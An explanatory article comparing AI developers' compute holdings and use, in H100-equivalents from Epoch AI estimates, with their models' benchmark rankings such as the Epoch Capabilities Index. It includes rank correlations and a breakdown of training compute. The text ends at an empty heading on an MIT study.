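# Whether a firm's compute holdings predict its position at the AI frontier

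## What counts as compute holdings, and what counts as the AI frontier?

Compute is the computing power that AI systems run on. It comes from AI chips, which perform enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use these chips to test research ideas, train models, and run the finished models for customers (known as inference). Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium.

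Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the year's spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion in its article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The article described the five developers richest in compute as "not necessarily the leaders in model quality", though one might expect the firms with the most chips to make the best models. Testing that expectation requires a measure of compute and a measure of quality, and there are several of each.

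### Chips and the H100-equivalent

A bare count of chips is a poor measure, because a recent chip can do several times the work of an older one. Epoch AI (2026) therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. An Nvidia GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. Epoch AI uses 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit operations.

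Peak speed is only one property of a chip. IFP, an American think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially the same chip as its predecessor, the H100, but with more and better memory, which makes it faster at running finished models. Both count as exactly 1.00 H100e. In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and the communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Two firms with equal H100e can therefore differ a good deal in how many users they can serve.

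The unit also doesn't account for idle time. A developer that keeps its chips busy gets more computation from the same H100e than one whose chips wait for data or repairs, and outsiders rarely know how busy a developer's chips are.

### Owning chips, using them, and training a model

Epoch AI's records of chip ownership credit the chips in a cloud data centre to the cloud company, whichever AI lab is using them. By this count, most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). A hyperscaler may rent its chips to outsiders, give them to its own AI lab, or use them in its other products. Meta and Google run large AI models to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google has stated that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025.

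Ownership figures also overstate working capacity. Epoch AI derives most of them from the revenue of chip makers, who book a sale well before the chip is running in a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters. Because fleets grew so fast in 2025, this delay implies that only about 70% of the chips Google owned at the end of the year were in operation.

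Compute use is the capacity a developer has available for research, training and inference, whether it owns or rents that capacity. The table lists the main arrangements in 2025 and 2026, as Epoch AI describes them.

| Developer | Main source of its compute | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Deals with Amazon and Google |
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon and Google | SpaceX and CoreWeave, from 2026 |
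| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Google | Google rents from SpaceX, from October 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Its parent, Meta | Meta rents from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | Oracle, in 2024 and probably since |

AI firms often supply compute to their competitors. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Those chips count towards SpaceX's holdings when measured by ownership, but towards Anthropic's when measured by use. Google is in a similar position on a larger scale. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the customers for Google's TPUs.

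The compute a lab uses is a much better measure of what it has to work with than the compute it owns, but it is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time, which it gave as electrical power. Epoch AI converts that power into chips, and a second estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending is within about 6% of the first for the end of 2025. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker and comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI. Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Faster growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the gap, but nobody outside the two companies can be sure.

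The largest unknown for the labs inside Google and Meta is their share of the parent company's chips. Epoch AI handles such unknowns by simulation. It draws each uncertain input thousands of times from a plausible range and reports the median result, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval. For Google DeepMind, the upper bound is two and a half times the lower bound. A developer's total also depends on whether it includes the capacity that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers, which can shift the total by 10 to 25%.

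Training compute, a third quantity, is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a particular model, so it describes a model rather than a firm and depends on time as well as chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100e running at 30% of its peak speed would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and the same cluster would perform twice as many in 180 days. A firm's fleet limits training compute but does little else to determine it. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu point out that before the final training run, developers spend compute on experiments, on generating synthetic data and on models that they never release. A training run can also use far fewer chips than the firm holds. By the end of 2024, Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000, and Meta never released the model.

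### How to rank the models

The AI frontier is the highest level of general capability that any released model has reached by a given date. Capability has no natural unit. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but a benchmark stops being informative once every good model scores near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI now publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

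The method comes from educational testing, where it serves to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as enough other models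 link them.

The fit yields only relative positions, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A score of 140 has no meaning by itself, but a gain of ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The calculation does not use compute, release date or developer, so a correlation between ECI and compute cannot be a product of the formula.

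Some evidence suggests that the scale measures more than skill at exams. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the "time horizons" that METR, a non-profit evaluator, uses to rate models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

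Each score has a 90% interval, except those of the two anchor models, because the other models are scored relative to them. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly seven points wide, about a third of the distance between the two anchors, which came out fourteen months apart. Leading developers' scores are often closer together than this. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the top ten models' scores spanned no more than the frontier was gaining in four or five months. A gap of a point or two between neighbouring models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

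Scores from different editions of the index should not be mixed. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. Epoch AI also adds benchmarks. The index had grown to 41 by the time of its mid-2026 overview, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported seven further additions that July. Epoch AI has also replaced its original statistical method with a Bayesian one, which changes how it computes scores and intervals.

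Some of the index's weaknesses come from the benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks, which found that 2% to 42% of questions were invalid, depending on the benchmark. Developers can also choose which results to publish, though Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests. They can also tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI makes open models, including those from many Chinese developers, look closer to the frontier than they are.

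Google DeepMind funded the work of Ho and colleagues and employs two of the five authors. Epoch AI holds full rights to the index and runs it independently. The formula has no term that could favour a particular developer, but choosing the benchmarks still requires judgement.

That choice also underlies the argument that the ECI underrates Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their general score predicted, and that several scored lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns across the whole dataset. One general dimension accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A smaller one combined strength at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, with weakness at vision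 and advanced mathematics. The five models that ranked highest on this second dimension were all Claude models. Because it is statistically independent of the first, skill of that kind adds little to a single general score. Someone who wants AI mainly for long coding jobs could reasonably rank Claude higher than the ECI does. But the second dimension was only borderline significant, and the models at its extremes date from 2024 and 2025. Giving weight to images and mathematics is also not an error if the ECI should measure general capability.

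Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, bases its Intelligence Index on evaluations it runs itself. It sometimes tests models before release, as it did with Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic gave it early access. Because the firm tests models uniformly, selective reporting by developers doesn't affect the ranking, but the firm's choice of tests still does. The index and the ECI use unrelated scales, so only their orderings can be compared.

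The Arena leaderboard ranks models by human votes. Visitors see two anonymous answers to a prompt and choose the better one, and the site converts the results into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI found the top four firms within 25 points of each other in March 2026. Under the usual chess formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 53 or 54 percent of votes. The votes also reflect which answers people like, and those are not always the correct ones. In a 2025 analysis summarised by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena-style data improves results on Arena-style tests, and warned that developers who can try out private variants of a model gain an advantage in the ranking. Critics accused Meta of using specialised variants in this way for Llama 4, which Meta disputed.

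Public rankings compare firms by their latest releases and leave out models that a developer keeps to itself. A lab may hold a stronger system for months while it tests it for safety or waits for enough chips to serve it, and during that time the rankings don't reflect what the lab's compute has produced. A developer that releases rarely can also look stagnant until it publishes.

### Three claims about compute and leadership

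People who argue that compute decides the AI race may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that a lab needs a large amount of compute to compete at all. A developer that reached the frontier with little compute would refute it. Even if the claim is true, it can't be used to rank the labs that have enough. Epoch AI's definition of a frontier developer allows for exceptions. It includes labs with fewer resources whose models are competitive worldwide, and Epoch AI names the leading Chinese labs as examples.

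A stronger claim is that firms with more compute rank higher. Testing it requires comparing firms' compute and model quality at the same date, and the result may depend on whether "compute" means the chips a firm owns or the chips its lab can use. A hyperscaler that rents most of its chips to competitors could own the most chips but trail in both the compute available to its lab and the quality of its models.

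Forecasts based on compute assume that today's holdings predict tomorrow's leader. This could be true even if holdings don't match current rankings, since new chips take time to turn into new models. Even a perfect match today could fail to predict the later leader, because holdings change so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and SpaceX agreed to hand Colossus 1 over to Anthropic only twenty months after its first chips began operating.

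## Do the firms with the most compute have the best models?

The firms that own the most chips often don't have the best models. The amount of compute an AI lab uses matches the quality of its models more closely, but usable estimates exist for only five labs, and some are rough.

### Who owns the chips

Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The five hyperscalers held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's count.

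None of the five publishes a full count of its chips. Epoch AI therefore starts from the revenue of Nvidia, which has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre sales. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates. For Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia, it also checks that the implied purchases are a plausible share of the firm's capital spending. It then adds the chips that firms design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs.

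The table combines these sources. The totals for Google and Meta come directly from Epoch AI. Those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rough calculations that assume a given share of Nvidia's sales represents about as much compute for these firms as for Google and Meta.

| Owner | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 | Other chips | Fleet at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 9% | TPUs, 3.7 million H100e | 5.0 million H100e |
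| Microsoft | About 21% | Some AMD chips | 3 to 3.5 million |
| Meta | About 13% | AMD chips, 0.5 million H100e | 2.3 million |
| Amazon | About 9% | Trainium2, 0.9 million H100e | 2 to 2.5 million |
| Oracle | 7 to 8% | Few | About 1 million |

The five fleets add up to about 14 million H100e, consistent with 71% of a world total of about 20 million. Google ranks first because of its TPUs. In Nvidia chips alone, it had about 1.2 million H100e, fewer than Microsoft or Meta. Microsoft ranks second overall, and Amazon and Meta are too close to rank.

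### Large fleets without a leading model

Microsoft and Amazon both make their own AI models. In the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI used for a trend analysis in September 2026, Microsoft's highest score is 131.0, for Phi-4, and Amazon's is 123.9, for Nova Pro. Both models came out in December 2024, the same month as OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.7. Nova Pro also scored below the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which scored 126.2, but Nova Pro's 90% interval runs from 111 to 127, so the true order could be the reverse. Oracle has no model in the data.

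Phi-4 is weak evidence of what Microsoft could build with all its compute, because the Phi models are small. The three versions of Phi-3, the previous generation, have between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Phi-4 still outscored that Llama model by two points. Microsoft seems to have set out to make a good small model and succeeded.

The data run to August 2026 but contain no newer model from Microsoft or Amazon. A missing score doesn't show that a model performed badly, because Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it rates a model, and it concentrates on models that might be near the frontier. But testers would be unlikely to overlook a leading model from either company for 20 months. The top 20 of the *Models Engineering Index*, a small independent ranking of models on engineering tasks, also had no models from either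 company in November 2026, though it included models from 11 developers.

Other developers used much of the two companies' compute for their own models. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was its sole or main user. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used around 58% of all Amazon's Trainium2 capacity. Amazon's chips therefore helped Anthropic produce leading models.

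Microsoft and Amazon are clear counterexamples to the idea that owning the most chips brings the best models. They would also count against the idea that using the most compute brings the best models if their own model teams receive a lot of it, but nobody outside the companies knows how much those teams receive. Epoch AI considers it possible that the teams are "quite compute-rich" by now, given the size of the parent companies.

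### How much compute the labs use

Epoch AI has estimated compute use in December 2025 for the five American developers with the most resources.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's fleet and an assumed share |
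| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Power capacity from OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's fleet and an assumed share |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Known data centres |

The order differs a good deal from the order by ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, yet they come first and third. The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide, if chips take three months to install.

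Epoch AI bases its estimate for OpenAI on the 1,900 megawatts that the company disclosed. Its median estimate is 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment, after allowing for rounding and for doubt about whether the disclosed figure includes cooling and other overheads. The amount of compute this power supports depends on the chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so one megawatt supports about 690 H100e. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so one megawatt supports about 1,210. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier, which gives an average of roughly 890 H100e per megawatt and 1.74 million in total.

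The estimate for Anthropic uses the same approach, but with a less reliable power figure of about 1.4 gigawatts, taken from OpenAI's memo. Trainium2 chips probably used about half of that power, and they deliver about a fifth less computation per megawatt than the rest of Anthropic's chips. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

xAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. Together they held about 550,000 H100e.

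Google and Meta have the widest intervals, because the share of chips that goes to their labs is unknown. The calculation for Google DeepMind is:

4.98 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Epoch AI says the 46% estimate involves significant guesswork, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%. A small error would change the ranking, because DeepMind would have overtaken OpenAI at a share of 51% with the same working fleet.

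For Meta Superintelligence Labs, the calculation includes some rented capacity:

(2.31 million owned × 74% in operation × 52% for the lab) + 0.09 million rented ≈ 1.0 million H100e

Epoch AI puts the lab's 52% share of Meta's compute in a range of 33% to about 80%, which it describes as "vibe-sy". Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements. That doesn't show how Meta divided its AI chips, because capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 thought that 50 to 60% of Meta's chips went to recommendations, while SemiAnalysis estimated that the lab received about half of the year's additions. At a share of about 64%, Meta's lab would have had as much compute as Anthropic.

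It is also unclear which compute should count. Epoch AI tries to exclude the chips that run Google's and Meta's advertising systems, but research at these companies can serve both advertising and frontier models. Epoch AI also has no firm rule for whether to count image and video generation. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable older business, so their totals are less ambiguous.

All five figures include compute used for inference, and serving customers doesn't directly improve a model. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100e for research and training. A lab with fewer users could match that with a much smaller fleet. A ranking by research compute alone might therefore differ from the one in the table, but we can't produce it because the split at Google and Meta is too uncertain.

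The ranking can also change within a year. At the end of 2024, the median estimates were 420,000 H100e for DeepMind, 386,000 for OpenAI and 209,000 for Anthropic. During 2025, Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold, OpenAI's 4.5-fold and DeepMind's almost fourfold, so OpenAI moved ahead of DeepMind and Anthropic closed some of the relative gap to both.

### Comparing the two rankings

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The usual version is Spearman's coefficient, which for n labs without ties is

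ρ = 1 − (6 × Σd²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a lab's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The next table applies it to compute use in December 2025 and each lab's best ECI score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Lab | Rank by compute use | Best model and score | Rank by score | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 2 | 1 |
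| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 | 5 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | Grok 4.6, 156.2 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 120 = +0.6. The labs with more compute tended to have better models. Anthropic is the largest exception, with the best model but only the third-most compute.

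Ranking the firms by the compute they own gives a very different result. Google comes first, Meta second and xAI third, while OpenAI and Anthropic tie for last. The correlation between this ranking and model quality is −0.67, calculated from average ranks because of the tie. It is negative because the two labs with the best models rent nearly all their compute, presumably not because owning chips harms a lab.

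Both results depend on the date. The September data include release dates, so earlier rankings can be reconstructed on the same scale. For November 2026, the *Models Engineering Index* includes all five labs but covers only engineering tasks.

| Model scores | Labs from best to worst | Correlation with use | Correlation with ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, end of December 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta | +0.9 | −0.31 |
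| ECI, end of July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | +0.7 | −0.56 |
| ECI, 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta | +0.6 | −0.67 |
| *Models Engineering Index*, November 2026 | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI | +0.7 | +0.15 |

December 2025 is the only row that compares compute and models from the same date, and it shows the closest match. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were in the same order on both measures, and only Meta and xAI swapped places. Meta probably had more compute than xAI, but its best model was still Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133.0, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9. The coefficient uses only ranks, so it treats this 14-point gap as a difference of one place.

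The later rows compare new models with old compute estimates. Some delay is reasonable, but the firms' fleets have changed since those estimates. Anthropic now rents the Colossus 1 chips, which come to about 300,000 H100e, almost half of what xAI used in December. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic about equal by the end of 2026, at 5 to 6 gigawatts each. A ranking by current use could therefore fit the November scores better or worse than the table suggests.

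The change from July to September came from three releases between 5 and 13 August, by Meta, xAI and Google. All three labs improved, and xAI passed Meta by one point. The ownership column changed more between September and November, from −0.67 to +0.15, although the ownership figures are the same in both rows. Google moved from third to first, partly because of new models and perhaps partly because the November index tests different skills.

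ECI scores for late 2026 give a similar range of correlations with compute use. In November, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) listed Fable 5.2 and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the top two on the index. Their scores were about level. If Google was third, Meta fourth and xAI fifth, the correlation with compute use would be +0.7 with Anthropic first and +0.9 with OpenAI first.

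### How much five labs can prove

Five labs can stand in 120 different orders. If compute had nothing to do with quality, each order would be equally likely, and chance alone would often produce a fairly high coefficient:

| Correlation | Orders that reach it | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 or more | 21 of 120 | 18% |
| +0.7 or more | 14 of 120 | 12% |
| +0.9 or more | 5 of 120 | 4% |

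If compute and quality were unrelated, a value of +0.7 or more would thus occur about one time in eight or nine. The +0.9 for December 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the highest of several values from the same five labs and compute estimates, and testing several dates raises the chance of finding a high value. The four rows are closer to one test repeated with small changes than to four independent tests.

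Errors in the compute estimates add more doubt. If we make the simplifying assumption that the estimates are lognormal and independent, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI actually used more compute than DeepMind, and about a two-in-three chance that Anthropic used more than Meta's lab. In the September comparison, the result can fall anywhere from −0.4 to +1, depending on which values are chosen within the labs' 90% intervals. The extremes would require several errors in specific directions, so a moderately positive value remains more likely than a negative one.

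The scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in September, but their intervals overlap almost completely. If GPT-5.5 Pro was the better model, the correlation rises from +0.6 to +0.8. If Meta's model was also better than xAI's, it rises to +0.9.

The leader can also depend on which skill is measured. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. OpenAI, which had the most compute in December 2025, was therefore ahead of Anthropic in mathematics but behind it in software engineering.

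OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no lead since then has lasted much more than three months. Google took first place on another index, Artificial Analysis's revised Intelligence Index, in October 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*). Firms' compute holdings change more slowly than these rankings, so even a real link between compute and model quality would appear stronger in some months than in others.

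The sample of labs is also narrow. Epoch AI picked these five because they have a great deal of compute, and the largest user has less than three times as much as the smallest. Differences in staff, methods and release dates can easily outweigh a gap of that size. A sample that included much smaller developers would be a better test, but comparable estimates of their compute don't exist. Their scores suggest that including them could either strengthen or weaken the evidence that compute predicts model quality. The best model from Mistral AI, a French developer, scored 142.5 in the September data, far below all five labs, while Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot scored 157.3, slightly above Google's best.

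### Months behind the frontier

A gap in ECI points is easier to understand as time. Since September 2024, record scores have risen by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month, along a nearly straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the record-holding models. A lab's delay is the number of months since that line reached the score of the lab's best model. Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, which the line reached in early February 2026, so Google was about seven months behind on 1 September.

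The table applies this method to Epoch AI's data on two dates.

| Lab | Best model on 1 March 2026 | Months behind | Best model on 1 September 2026 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 2.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 5.1 | Grok 4.6 | 7.7 |
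| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 16.8 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.5 |

Meta's score in March was below 137 points, where the line starts, so its delay is calculated from a second line. Epoch AI fitted that line to earlier models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with o1.

Every lab, including the leader, is behind the line on both dates because the line keeps rising while labs prepare their next models. A lab that releases nothing falls one month further behind each month. Claude Fable 5 was about two weeks ahead of the line when it was released on 9 June 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro was almost six weeks ahead when it came out in April. By September, the line had risen to about 165 points, which no released model in the data had reached.

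Comparing models directly avoids this effect. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash just over five months after OpenAI had passed its score with GPT-5.4 Pro. Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 each came out about six months after OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model to score higher than either of them. But this method can be very sensitive to small differences in score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scored only 0.1 points less than Muse Spark 1.2. If it had scored slightly higher than Meta's model, Meta's delay would have been almost eight months.

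Uncertainty in the scores also makes the delays uncertain. The 90% interval for Gemini 3.7 Flash runs from 155.2 to 159.6, so Google's delay on 1 September could have been from 4.7 to 8.5 months. That range includes the central estimates of xAI's and Meta's delays.

These delays bear little relation to the size of the differences in compute. DeepMind used about two and a half times as much compute as xAI in December 2025, but in September it was less than a month ahead. By the median estimates, OpenAI used only about 10% more than DeepMind, but it was almost four months ahead. A single release can change a lab's delay by more than either gap. Meta's delay fell by more than a year in April 2026, when the company released Muse Spark, its first model in the data for a year.

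Google's position also changed soon after September. On 23 October, Epoch AI reported a score of 166 for Gemini 4 Argon and described Google as closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Argon was about three points below the score Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra, a gap of two to three months at the usual rate of progress. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored eight points above Argon, a gap of about seven months.

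## How much of a model's performance does training compute explain?

Training compute accounts for most of the performance gap between today's leading models and the much smaller ones of a few years ago. It predicts less well which rival has the best model at a given time, because rivals' training compute differs by much smaller factors and their methods vary a good deal.

A developer uses part of its compute to serve customers and divides the rest between experiments and the final training of the models it releases. The result of that final run then depends on the developer's methods. As a formula:

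effective compute = compute use × R&D share × final-run share × efficiency factor

Compute use here means the operations the fleet performs while the lab develops a model. Two labs with identical fleets can differ in each of the other three terms, and these differences multiply. Even with equal effective compute, the labs can get different benchmark scores.

### From the fleet to the final training run

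Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, with about $1.8 billion going to inference and $5 billion to research and development (R&D). The estimate relies on documents that investors received in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. It also assumes that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. On these figures, R&D took almost three-quarters of compute spending in 2024. Its share fell to about half in 2025, but the amount rose to roughly $8 billion.

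Anthropic seems to devote a larger share of its compute to R&D than OpenAI does. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If Anthropic had already put two-thirds of its compute into R&D in December 2025, it would have had about 790,000 H100e for R&D, compared with OpenAI's 870,000. OpenAI would then have led by about 10% in R&D compute, compared with its 46% lead in total compute.

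Most R&D compute never goes into a final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $480 million. That was about 7% of everything OpenAI spent on compute that year. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $480 million. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, and the middle of those ranges implies a cost of a little under $400 million.

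MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, published their R&D spending when they went public. Denain and Wu calculate final-run shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending.

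A growing R&D budget doesn't necessarily mean a larger final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though its R&D spending had risen sharply. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5's training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cost about $125 million on H100s at $2 an hour, running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, or less than 2% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2025. OpenAI trained other models that year, so the share spent on all final runs was higher.

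Differences in how labs divide their compute can outweigh differences in how much they have. Suppose one lab uses 70% of its compute for R&D and 20% of that for final training runs, while another uses 50% and 10%. The first lab then uses 14% of its compute to train the models it releases, and the second uses 5%. This 2.8-fold difference is about as large as the one between OpenAI's and xAI's total compute use in December 2025.

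But a high final-run share isn't always an advantage. Labs run experiments to find out which methods work, and better methods raise the efficiency factor. A lab that moved compute from experiments to its final run could end up with less effective compute.

### Efficiency and the benchmark

A lab whose methods are twice as efficient as another's can get the same result with half the training compute. The largest recent gain in efficiency came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

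Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict large amounts of text, and post-training shapes how it responds. Until about September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then allowed a model to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can cut pre-training to $20 million and leave post-training at $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

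An improvement like this changes the ranking only until rivals adopt it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. The article also argues that labs with more compute have an advantage in finding new methods, since they can test more ideas at scale. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The five American labs with the most compute are all within a factor of ten of each other.

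Efficiency also depends on what the benchmark tests. When DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and several orders of magnitude on mathematics problems (MATH). A single efficiency factor for a whole company therefore averages gains that may differ a great deal between skills.

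### The MIT study of 809 models

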